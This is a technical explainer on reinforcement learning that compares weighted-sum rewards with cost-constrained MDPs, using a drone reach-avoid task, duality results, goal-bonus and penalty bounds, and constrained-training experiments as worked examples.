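# Weighted-sum rewards and cost thresholds in reinforcement learning: when the substitute problem misses the intended policy

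## The original problem, the weighted sum and the constrained problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings and picks an *action*. The surroundings then move to a new state and return a number, the *reward*. Training pushes the agent towards the behaviour that collects the most total reward. Designers' goals often don't come as a single number. They want a job finished, certain accidents ruled out, and little fuel or money used. Most learning algorithms can't work with such goals directly, so researchers give them a *surrogate*, a nearby problem that the algorithms can solve, and hope that its solution is also what the designer wanted. Whether it is depends on the details of both problems, so both need to be stated in full.

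### A drone that has to arrive

A drone must cross a city and reach its destination without hitting a building, using as little battery as possible. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) trains agents on a simulated version of this task, among others. The simulated city is a square 60 units wide, with wind that pushes the drone about, and the drone succeeds when it comes within 4 units of the centre. The state describes the drone's position and motion, the action is the control input, and states inside buildings are *unsafe*. The *cost* of each step is a term that grows with the square of the control input, plus a constant for the power the drone needs to stay in the air.

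A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A *deterministic* policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a *randomised* policy chooses by chance. Either kind covers every state the drone might be in, whereas a flight plan works only from one starting point. When the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, the set-up is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP.

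Adding up the costs along a run gives the cumulative cost, and the same goes for reward. Most algorithms also apply a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1 by which they multiply each later step's reward and cost once more. Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as modelling how much weight to put on future rewards. So and colleagues use γ = 0.99, at which a unit of battery spent a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a unit spent now. Discounting keeps the sums finite when runs have no end, and it helps the standard learning updates to converge. It also causes some trouble, as will appear shortly. The expected discounted totals under a policy π are

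$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where r and c are the reward and cost of a single step, taken in state s with action a.

### What the designer wants solved

So and colleagues call the drone's task a *minimum-cost reach-avoid problem*. Write $x_t$ for the state at step t, f for the law of motion, $\mathcal G$ for the set of goal states and $\mathcal F$ for the set of unsafe ones. From a given starting state the problem is

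$$\min_{\pi,\,T}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(x_t,\pi(x_t))$$

subject to

$$x_T\in\mathcal G,\qquad x_t\notin\mathcal F\ \text{ for } t=0,\dots,T,\qquad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,\pi(x_t)).$$

In words, the drone must be in the goal at time T, must have entered no unsafe state up to then, and must have used as little battery as possible. This statement contains no reward and no exchange rate between battery use and arrival. A policy that saves half the battery by failing to arrive is not a solution. The cost is also not discounted.

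The problem is unusual in two ways. First, the finishing time, T, is chosen along with the policy. A fixed deadline could rule out slow, low-cost routes or force the drone to keep flying after it had arrived, and an infinite horizon would keep adding costs indefinitely. Second, the goal condition applies only at time T, whereas the ban on unsafe states holds at every step. The drone may spend any number of steps outside the goal, provided that it gets there. According to So and colleagues, these two differences prevent the straightforward use of existing methods.

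The free finishing time is fairly standard. Borkar, in *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes*, lists "cost till exit time" among the commonly considered criteria, which is the expected cost up to the moment when the state first leaves a prescribed region. If that region is everything outside the goal, the criterion has a free finishing time, but it doesn't require the agent ever to leave. If staying in some state outside the goal incurs no cost, an agent that minimises cost till exit can stay there for ever. So the difficulty comes mostly from having to enforce the goal condition while minimising something else.

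So and colleagues also assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is not true in real wind. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, restate the problem for random outcomes. Their example is a warehouse vehicle that must reach a loading dock on as little battery as possible without colliding with workers whose movements it cannot predict. They require the probability of reaching the goal before entering an unsafe state to be at least p. From any state where some policy can meet this requirement, the chosen policy must meet it at the lowest expected cost (discounted, in their version). From the other states, it maximises the probability of success. The designer has to choose p, but p expresses how much failure is tolerable, and people can often say that before the problem is solved.

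### Two substitutes

Both surrogates first add a reward for reaching the goal, which the original problem lacks. In most of So and colleagues' tasks, this is a fixed *goal bonus* of 20 that the agent receives on entering the goal region.

The first surrogate is the *weighted sum*, also known as scalarisation:

$$\max_\pi\ R(\pi)-w\,C(\pi),\qquad w\ge 0.$$

The *weight* w is the amount of reward that one unit of cost cancels. Collisions add a further penalty to the same sum. For example, So and colleagues add 20 for each step in an unsafe state to the ordinary cost, then multiply the total by w. This combines everything the designer cares about into one reward signal that any ordinary algorithm can use.

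The second surrogate is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP:

$$\max_\pi\ R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le X.$$

Here X is the *cost threshold*. So and colleagues add a second constraint for safety, which requires the expected discounted number of unsafe steps, times a constant, to be at most zero. Since a count cannot be negative, an expected count of zero means that the policy enters unsafe states with probability zero. The CMDP therefore preserves the ban on unsafe states exactly. The designer knows the threshold for this constraint before training begins, but X has no such natural value.

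This surrogate swaps the roles of the two quantities. In the drone's task, cost was to be minimised and arrival was the condition. The surrogate maximises arrival and puts an upper bound on cost, so once a policy meets the bound, lowering its cost further does not improve its value in the CMDP. In an example from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs, which Gattami and colleagues retell, the bounded quantities were constraints from the start. A controller runs a single-server queue and tries to keep delays short, while the cost of service must stay below one bound and a cost tied to throughput below another. Somebody presumably had reasons for those bounds.

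If the designer keeps cost as the objective and constrains arrival instead, discounting causes a problem. Suppose the discounted value of arriving, $\gamma^T$ averaged over runs, must reach some minimum. At γ = 0.99, a drone that arrives at step 51 in every run scores about 0.60, and so does a drone that arrives at step 29 in four runs out of five and never arrives in the fifth. No minimum separates the reliable drone from the unreliable one. Pan and colleagues find the same effect in their own method. When the journey is long, $\gamma^T$ shrinks the learned value even if success is very likely, and they argue that adjusting γ alone cannot remove the problem.

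The objection disappears without discounting, because one could give a reward of 1 on the first arrival, require the expected total reward to equal 1, and minimise cost under that constraint. The claim by So and colleagues that the minimum-cost reach-avoid problem "cannot be posed as a CMDP" therefore seems right about the discounted CMDPs against which they test their method, but too strong for constrained decision problems in general. Borkar includes both undiscounted total cost and cost until exit time among the criteria that the convex methods described next can handle.

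### Visit frequencies and the achievable set

To see what either surrogate can and cannot pick out, it helps to stop thinking about policies and think about how often each policy does what. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records this. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$\omega_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,p_t(s\mid\pi),$$

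where $p_t(s\mid\pi)$ is the probability of being in state s at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes all the entries add up to 1. One can read the formula as follows: suppose that after every step the run ends with probability 1 − γ; then ω(s,a) is the probability that the last thing the agent did was to take action a in state s.

Expected reward is the sum, over states and actions, of these frequencies times the reward, divided by 1 − γ, and expected cost has the same form, with cost in place of reward, as *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in a proof. Both are linear in ω. Two different policies with the same frequencies have the same R and C.

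Not every table of frequencies is possible. The entries cannot be negative, and they have to respect the flow of the process, because an agent cannot be in a state more often than it arrives there. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives the condition for runs of fixed length: the frequency of a state at one step equals the sum, over all states and actions one step earlier, of their frequency times the chance of moving from there to the state in question. With finitely many states and actions this is a finite list of linear equations and inequalities, and the tables that satisfy it form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Conversely, every such table belongs to some policy. To find it, divide the frequency of each action in a state by the total frequency of that state:

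$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\omega(s,a)}{\sum_b \omega(s,b)}.$$

(In a state that the agent never visits, any choice will do.)

The absence of dents has a simple explanation. Take two policies, and let the drone toss a coin before take-off to decide which of them to follow. Its frequencies are then the average of the two tables, so its expected reward and expected cost are averages too. The drone has to remember how the coin fell, which an ordinary policy cannot do, but the division above turns the averaged table into a single policy that randomises state by state and needs no memory. A biased coin gives any other mixture. Hence every point on the straight line between two achievable points is itself achievable, and that is what convexity means. Deterministic policies alone do not have this property, since a finite problem has only finitely many of them and they give isolated points. Li, Ju and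 Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that the *achievable set*, the set of expected totals that some policy attains, is a convex polytope whose corners all come from deterministic policies. (Their proof assumes that a run may start in any state.)

A drawing with made-up numbers shows how this looks. Put expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical one, and suppose that a drone on a launch pad has four deterministic policies:

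- It stays on the pad, at cost 0 and reward 0.
- It drifts with the wind and arrives at step 51. The cost is 4, and the bonus of 20 is worth about 12 after discounting.
- It flies straight and arrives at step 29, at cost 10 and reward 15.
- It wanders and arrives at step 69, at cost 6 and reward 10.

The pad, the drifting route and the straight route are the corners of a triangle, and the wandering route falls inside it. Flipping a fair coin to choose between drifting and flying straight gives cost 7 and reward 13.5, a point on the upper edge where no deterministic policy lies. In Li and colleagues' terms, drifting *dominates* wandering because it is at least as good on both cost and reward and strictly better on one. Maximising a weighted sum means sliding a line of slope w upwards and taking the last point of the triangle that it touches. Applying a cost threshold means drawing a vertical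 line at X and taking the highest point of the triangle on or to the left of it.

Drifting solves the original problem here because it is the lowest-cost policy that reaches the goal. The plot doesn't show whether a policy reaches the goal, since both axes are averages over runs and the goal condition applies to each run separately. For example, a policy that stays on the pad or drifts with equal probability has cost 2 and reward 6. It lies on the upper edge and no policy dominates it, even though the drone never takes off in half of all runs. A goal bonus can replace the goal condition only if its size happens to make the surrogate problem yield the intended policy.

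### Two starts

An example from So and colleagues, small enough to check by hand, serves as the test case for both surrogates below. A run begins at A or B with equal probability, and the agent makes one move, left or right. From A, left reaches a goal at cost 10 and right reaches another goal at cost 20. From B, left reaches a goal at cost 30 and right reaches a dead end at cost 0. There are no unsafe states and only four deterministic policies.

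| From A | From B | Expected cost | Reaches a goal from both starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 20 | yes |
| right | left | 25 | yes |
| left | right | 5 | no |
| right | right | 10 | no |

The intended policy goes left from both starts, at an expected cost of 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 30 = 20. From A, both moves reach a goal and left has the lower cost. Left has a high cost from B, but it is the only move that reaches a goal from there. If the agent goes left with probability $p_A$ at A and $p_B$ at B, the expected cost is $10-5p_A+15p_B$. Minimising that alone would send every run from B into the dead end, where the agent can stay at no cost. Using cost till exit time as the objective does not prevent this.

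Both surrogate problems need rewards. In the example, So and colleagues assign 10 to the lower-cost goal from A, 20 to the higher-cost goal from A, 20 to the goal from B and 0 to the dead end. The original problem does not dictate these values, and the designer had no reason to prefer the higher-cost goal. So and colleagues argue that, with these rewards, no weight w or threshold X produces the intended policy.

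A defender of the weighted sum can reply that the designer picked bad rewards, and that a single signal is enough with the right ones. Others would state cost as a constraint, because a limit on cost has a meaning that a weight lacks. Both approaches are surrogates, and So and colleagues would rather train the agent on the original problem. Pan and colleagues have the same aim for stochastic environments, but their algorithm still optimises a surrogate, built on an estimate of the probability of reaching the goal safely.

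## The case for a weighted sum with the right weights

Defenders of the weighted sum who blame the rewards in the two-start example have to show that better rewards and weights exist, and that a designer can find them without solving the problem first.

### A supporting line at every efficient point

The argument that the right weight exists is mostly geometric. Call a point of the achievable set *efficient* if no policy dominates it, and let E be such a point. On the plot of reward against cost, the points that would dominate E lie above it, to its left, or both, and none of them is achievable. The achievable set and this quadrant of better points are both convex and don't overlap, so by a standard theorem a straight line separates them. This line, called a *supporting line*, passes through E and has the whole achievable set on or below it. It cannot slope downwards, because it would then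 cut into the quadrant. If its slope is w, then R − wC is constant along the line and smaller below it, so E maximises the weighted sum with weight w.

A vertical supporting line would correspond to an infinite weight. With finitely many states and actions, the achievable set is a polygon, and every efficient point has a supporting line that isn't vertical.

For the drone on the launch pad, the upper edge of the triangle has slope 3 from the pad to the drifting route and slope 0.5 from there to the straight route. Any weight between 0.5 and 3 therefore makes drifting the best policy. A smaller weight makes the drone fly straight, and a larger one keeps it on the pad. The range that works is fairly wide, so the designer doesn't need to find an exact weight.

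### Zero duality gap

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, extend the geometric argument to continuous states and actions and to any number of constraints. They begin with a CMDP. For a single cost threshold X, its *Lagrangian* is

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-X\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

For a fixed λ, this is the weighted sum with w = λ, plus the constant λX. Let d(λ) be its maximum over all policies. If a policy respects the threshold, C − X is at most zero, so the second term never lowers the policy's score. Therefore d(λ) is at least the best reward available under the constraint. The *duality gap* is the smallest d(λ) minus that best reward.

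With X = 7, the drone's best reward is 13.5, which it gets by flipping a coin between drifting and flying straight. The bound d(λ) is 15 at λ = 0 and λ = 1 but 13.5 at λ = 0.5, so the gap between the bound and the best reward is zero.

Paternain and colleagues prove that this always happens if rewards and costs per step are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, a condition known as *strict feasibility* or Slater's condition. Their proof shows that the best reward is a concave function of the thresholds because the set of occupancy measures is convex. They also show that using a neural network for the policy introduces only a small error. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ).

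Strict feasibility excludes the important case of a ban on unsafe states. The ban requires the expected count of visits to those states to be at most zero, and no policy can bring a count below zero. Finite problems don't need strict feasibility, because their achievable set is a polytope. The theorem also assumes a single set of transition probabilities, even if the agent has to learn them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which the policy must do well under the worst of a range of transition probabilities. The duality gap in that example is positive and closes only when the range shrinks to a single value.

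The theorem equates two values, the best constrained reward and the smallest d(λ), but not the two problems' sets of optimal policies. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that every optimal policy of the constrained problem also maximises the weighted sum at the right λ, but other policies may achieve the same weighted sum.

The geometric argument also yields a weight only for efficient points, and whether the intended policy is efficient depends on the rewards. The original problem contains no rewards, so anyone defending the weighted sum still has to say how to choose them.

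### A bonus above the largest unavoidable cost

The simplest method is to give the same large bonus K at every goal. Suppose there is no discounting, an action in a given state always has the same result, and costs are never negative. A run ends when the agent reaches a goal and receives K, or enters an unsafe state and receives nothing.

Let C*(s) be the lowest cost at which any policy gets safely from start s to a goal. The policy that achieves this earns K − wC*(s). A run that never reaches a goal earns at most zero. Arriving is therefore better than every way of failing if

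$$K>w\,C^*(s).$$

Every run that reaches a goal collects the same bonus K, so among these runs the agent can only improve on K − wC by lowering C. K therefore affects whether the agent goes to a goal, but not which route it takes. For the agent to go to a goal from every start that can reach one, K must exceed w times the largest C*(s) among those starts. This is the *unavoidable* cost from the worst start, which the agent incurs even if it makes no mistakes.

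In the two-start example, the unavoidable costs are 10 from A and 30 from B. With w = 1 and K = 31, going left from A earns 21 and going right earns 11. From B, going left earns 1 and the dead end earns 0. The agent therefore goes left from both starts, as the designer intended. The argument sets no upper limit on K, so a bonus of a million would work equally well.

This matters for the question of what the designer has to know in advance. The recipe requires an upper bound on a cost, and a loose bound will do. An engineer who is sure that a full battery suffices for the crossing from every start can set K just above w times a full battery, without knowing the best route from anywhere. (Discounting spoils the recipe, because a bonus that shrinks with time is no longer the same for every run that arrives.)

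### When success is a matter of probability

In a random environment the agent may have to choose between a cheap policy and a more reliable one. Let the cheap policy succeed with probability p at expected cost C, and let the other succeed with probability p + Δp at expected cost C + Δc. The weighted sum favours the reliable policy if

$$K(p+\Delta p)-w(C+\Delta c)>Kp-wC,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad K>\frac{w\,\Delta c}{\Delta p}.$$

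If w = 1 and the reliable policy costs 5 units more for an extra 0.001 of success probability, K must be above 5/0.001 = 5,000. The required bonus now depends on how small a difference in reliability the designer cares about, and the capacity of a full battery no longer limits it. But a finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies. If their costs are finite, the largest ratio of extra cost to extra success probability is also finite, and any K above it ranks these policies by success probability first and by cost second.

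Researchers in planning, where the program computes a policy from known transition probabilities, reached a similar result for *dead ends*, states from which no policy can reach the goal. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, distinguish two kinds of failure. A traveller who misses a concert because of a late connection loses the price of the ticket, so a finite penalty D describes the loss. For climbers on Everest, they treat the penalty as infinite. Every policy then has an infinite expected cost, so they rank policies by the probability of reaching the goal and break ties by the expected cost of the runs that reach it. A finite penalty for failing ranks policies the same way as an equal bonus for succeeding, because if C is the expected cost before the penalty and p is the probability of reaching the goal, C + D(1 − p) is smallest exactly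 where Dp − C is largest.

They prove that some finite threshold exists above which the penalised problem has the same optimal policies as the infinite-penalty one. They illustrate what goes wrong at or below the threshold with a choice between an action that costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time and an action that costs 3 and always reaches it. At D = 4, both have an expected total of 3, and the solver may return either. The formula above also gives 2/0.5 = 4.

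As stated, the theorem seems slightly too strong. The penalised problem counts the money spent in failed runs, while the tie-break counts only successful runs. If two policies are equally likely to succeed but one spends more in its failed runs, the two criteria can rank them differently, however large D is. The criteria still agree about the probability of success, and the discrepancy disappears when some policy is certain to succeed.

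Kolobov and colleagues don't know of a principled way to choose D, though they find it easy to guess by looking at the problem. They tried D = 500 on 21 benchmark problems from planning competitions, most with unavoidable dead ends, and every time it gave a policy that was optimal under both criteria.

### Penalties for unsafe states

The ban on unsafe states can go into the same sum as a penalty. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study this for deterministic systems with discounting. They define the risk of a run as the discount factor raised to the time of failure, or zero if the run never fails, and subtract p times this risk from the return. Under mild assumptions on the dynamics, there is a finite p for which every optimal controller avoids failure wherever possible and is also optimal for the constrained task. Any larger p works too, because safe controllers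 have zero risk and so their penalized returns stay the same. The result covers constraints that require zero risk, which strict feasibility excludes, and it holds despite the discounting.

How large must the penalty be? Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a formula for undiscounted tasks in which entering an unsafe state ends the run:

$$\bar R_{\min}=\min\Big\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}.$$

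Here $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards per step. D is now the *diameter*, the longest expected finishing time among policies that are sure to finish, and C is the *controllability*, the smallest difference that switching policies makes to the probability of ending safely. The second term has the same form as Δc/Δp, dividing the largest possible difference in reward by the smallest difference in safety. In the simplest deterministic case, the goal is two steps away at a reward of −1 per step, and an unsafe state is one step away. The formula gives a penalty of −2, and any harsher penalty makes the agent go to the goal.

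Nangue Tasse and colleagues define C in a way that makes it zero whenever two policies are equally safe, and the formula then breaks down. Their argument seems to require only the smallest difference in safety among policies that do differ. They also claim that any milder penalty produces unsafe policies whatever the task, which cannot hold for a task whose safest route also earns the most reward. The formula is better read as giving a penalty that suffices in the worst case.

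An agent can't easily compute D or C from experience, so their algorithm instead sets the reward in unsafe states to the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far. They tested it on a simulated robot that drives to a goal among obstacles, in a version of the task where any collision ends the run. They compared it with two constrained methods, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a method with a Lagrange multiplier, both with a cost threshold of 0. Over ten training runs each, the constrained methods failed fairly often, at about the same rate as an ordinary algorithm with no safety device, while the learned penalty sharply reduced failures. It also collected less reward, some of which the task gave just for moving towards the goal. These results come from one modified task, and the researchers were testing their own method. However, Massiani and colleagues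 cite a separate benchmark on the same family of tasks in which penalty methods found controllers that satisfied the constraints and outperformed CPO.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* extends the case from robots to goals of every kind. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, call it a background assumption of the whole field. It appeals to defenders because, if it is true, researchers have one problem to solve, and every improvement in solving it serves every goal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues invoke it to argue that a designer who is unhappy with the agent's behaviour should look for a better reward function before adding a second signal.

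Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what has to be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They represent a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Five axioms are necessary and sufficient for a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, summed with a discount that may vary from step to step:

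- *Completeness*: the designer can compare any two distributions.
- *Transitivity*: preferences don't run in circles.
- *Independence*: mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one is better.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by that step's discount, and does nothing else.

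Taken literally, the minimum-cost reach-avoid problem violates continuity. Let A be arriving at cost 10, B arriving at cost 20, and C failing at cost 0. A designer who puts arrival before everything prefers A to B and B to C. A gamble between A and C is then worse than B if it has any chance of C and better if it has none, so there is no break-even point. A finite arrival bonus K always creates one. With K = 31 and a cost weight of w = 1, the three outcomes are worth 21, 11 and 0, so the agent would accept a failure rate of up to about 48% to save 10 units of cost. With K = 5,000, it would accept up to about 0.2%.

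So a weighted sum can't express "arrival first" as a preference over all conceivable gambles. It can still pick the right policy in an environment that doesn't offer the bad gambles, which is all the large-bonus argument is meant to show. A defender can also deny that designers have the stricter preference. Few operators of delivery drones would drain an entire battery to raise the chance of arrival by one in a billion. Those who wouldn't have an exchange rate between battery and arrival, which K represents. It is harder to accept that the Everest climbers have such a rate. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the general restriction that a reward function can encode only goals that involve neither incomparable options nor values without a common measure.

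Abel and colleagues find tasks that no reward can express within a fixed environment. In one example there are two states with two actions each, and the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal also makes the fourth optimal. A reward can always single out one deterministic policy by giving 1 for that policy's action in each state and 0 for any other action. But a designer who already knew the policy wouldn't need to train an agent, and using a large bonus requires knowing much less.

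### Learning from one signal

As Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, fixing the weights turns a constrained problem into a plain MDP that standard algorithms can solve. The agent estimates one *value function*, the expected total reward from each state onwards, and has no multipliers to update. Some deterministic policy is always optimal, so the final policy doesn't need to randomise. In planning, Kolobov and colleagues solved the penalised version of every benchmark at least ten times faster than the infinite-penalty version, which requires finding the best success probability and then the lowest cost.

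Penalties can even enforce a cost limit. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) add the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalise every run that exceeds the limit. They prove that once the penalty exceeds some finite value, the optimal policy keeps expected cost within the limit, but they don't prove that it earns the most reward possible within that limit. They train the policy with lightly modified versions of two standard algorithms.

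Critics object that very large bonuses and penalties make learning unstable, but there is little measured evidence on this. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained agents in a small grid with a pool of lava, where a random action replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time. They varied the penalty for entering the lava from 0 to −5, against a reward of −0.1 per step. Larger penalties slowed convergence but did not make training collapse, while small ones led to unsafe policies. However, this range is modest compared with a bonus of 5,000. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty may lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. The success of D = 500 is weak evidence that learning would be stable, because a planner that knows the probabilities doesn't have to estimate anything from noisy runs.

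With K = 5,000 and a success probability of 0.999, the bonus alone gives the return of a single run a standard deviation of about 158. An agent that sees only the sum needs roughly 25,000 runs to estimate a policy's average return to within one unit, and so notice that one of two equally reliable routes has a cost one unit lower. Keeping cost as a separate signal would avoid that noise, but detecting a difference of 0.001 in reliability takes thousands of runs under any method.

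The defender's best reply is to keep the penalty no larger than necessary. Nangue Tasse and colleagues start the penalty at zero and raise it as the agent's value estimates spread out. Jiang and colleagues start with a high penalty and cut it by 5% whenever all recent runs have stayed within the limit, until it reaches a fixed floor. Both methods give up some of the weighted sum's simplicity, because the weight changes during training, much as a Lagrange multiplier does.

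## The case for stating cost as a constraint

A penalty that changes during training needs a rule for when to stop changing. Jiang and colleagues reduce the penalty only while every recent run stays within a cost limit, so the designer has to state that limit first. Advocates of constraints would make the limit the designer's main choice and have the training algorithm find the penalty weight.

### A fine or a collision rate

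Altman's 1999 book set out the general framework of CMDPs. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed it as the standard for *safe exploration*, the problem of keeping an agent from causing harm while it learns by trial and error. OpenAI's post *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine and trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. Under a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

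Ray and colleagues see two problems with a fixed penalty. First, nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce a given level of safety. If it is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a penalty that leads to safe behaviour by the end of training doesn't limit accidents during training. A constraint solves this second problem only if the algorithm satisfies it throughout training, and the most common algorithms often don't.

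They also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A threshold can be set at that point, whereas a weighted sum keeps rewarding the agent for reducing the cost past it.

Critics reply that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, so constraints may only move the mistake from one function to the other. Ray and colleagues answer that an agent can learn cost functions from human data, just as it can learn rewards. They also conjecture, without testing it, that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than rewards do, because a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building.

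### An example that no weight solves

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a broader case that covers deep learning in general. They argue that a designer with a non-negotiable requirement should state it as a constraint instead of adding it to the objective with a fixed weight. One reason is that the two problems can have different solutions. Their example is

$$\min_{0\le x\le \pi/2}\ \cos x\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sin x\le\varepsilon.$$

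On this interval cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best x is the largest one the constraint allows. For ε = 0.5, that is π/6, or about 0.52, where cos x is about 0.87.

The weighted version minimises cos x + c sin x for some fixed c ≥ 0. Its second derivative, −cos x − c sin x, is negative inside the interval, so the function is concave and its minimum is at one of the ends. The value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. The minimum is therefore at π/2 when c < 1, where sin x is twice the limit, and at 0 when c > 1, where none of the allowance is used. The two ends tie at c = 1. Setting c to the Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem, about 0.58, doesn't help, because although the slope is then zero at π/6, that point is the maximum over the interval.

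This example is consistent with the theorem of Paternain and colleagues, because its solution has to be a single x, whereas a policy can randomise. If a fair coin decides between 0 and π/2, the expected values of sin x and cos x are both 0.5. The first is exactly at the limit, and the second is better than 0.87. With c = 1, this coin toss is among the optimal solutions, so the example doesn't show that weights fail in a CMDP with randomised policies. The example still matters to a designer who wants one deterministic policy, or one model that fits in a phone's memory. Choosing at random between a model that is far too large and one that is needlessly small would leave half of the phones with a model they can't run.

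A fixed weight can also solve the example if it applies only to the excess over the limit:

$$\min_{0\le x\le \pi/2}\ \cos x+c\,\max(0,\ \sin x-0.5).$$

Up to π/6 there is no penalty, and cos x keeps falling. Beyond π/6 the curve is an arch again, starting at 0.87 and ending at 0.5c, so any c above about 1.73 makes π/6 the best choice. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on violations from their criticism. This exemption also covers the penalties for unsafe states that Massiani and colleagues study, because any cost is excess when the limit is zero. The example is therefore an argument against leaving the limit out of the objective, not against fixed weights in themselves.

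### Seven runs to reach one target

Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it takes work. A weight sets a trade-off between the objective and the constrained quantity, so the designer must train with it to learn what level of that quantity it produces. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits, in which at most half of the connections may stay active. They multiplied the active share by a coefficient, added the result to the loss, and searched for the right coefficient by bisection.

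| Run | Coefficient | Active connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

They stopped after the seventh run because it came within one percentage point of 50%. They cite earlier work in which a constrained method solved the same problem in one run. In their own timings, a constrained run took about 8.3 minutes and a penalised run about 8.2, so the seven-run search would take nearly an hour.

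If the limit is applied strictly, the final network breaks it, and the sixth run had already met it. Ramirez and colleagues say that overshooting hurts performance, but training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs. The experiment therefore shows that searching for a coefficient can take repeated training runs, but not that a poor choice of coefficient hurts performance.

Their other test does show such a loss. A linear classifier sorts 400 points, split evenly between two classes, and must give the first class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Because only half the points belong to that class, meeting this requirement lowers accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values between 0 and 100 as fixed weights, then used the same values as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier. No fixed weight brought the average probability within a percentage point of the target.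 The average was 54% at a weight of 1 and 75% at a weight of 2.15, where accuracy was 74%. Larger weights lowered accuracy to about 50%. With the multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached 70%, at an accuracy of 84%. The other five were the smallest, and they changed the multiplier too slowly or, in the case of zero, not at all.

The successful runs ended with a multiplier close to 1.83, so a fixed weight near that value would probably have worked too, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer search might find one. But the usable weights lie somewhere between 1 and 4.6, probably in a small part of that range, while the usable step sizes run from 0.002 to 100.

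In *TARC*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence from a simulated four-legged robot. They trained it to choose both an action and how long to hold it, because each query to the policy takes computing power. Raising a fixed penalty per query reduces the number of queries, but the designer has to train the robot to find out by how much. When they instead set a query budget and let a multiplier adjust the penalty, the robot's query rate deviated from the target by less than 5% on average across four budgets.

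### Requirements and preferences

Ramirez and colleagues' remaining argument is that stating a limit makes developers more accountable. Suppose a language model must give no unsafe answers and its developers express this as a penalty. Lowering the penalty a little may make the model more helpful but also lead to a few unsafe answers, and the change passes for routine tuning. If the developers have stated a limit, anyone can check whether the model meets it, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Developers who use a penalty can still measure and publish the rate of unsafe answers, as Ramirez and colleagues concede, but the penalty does not commit them to a rate in advance.

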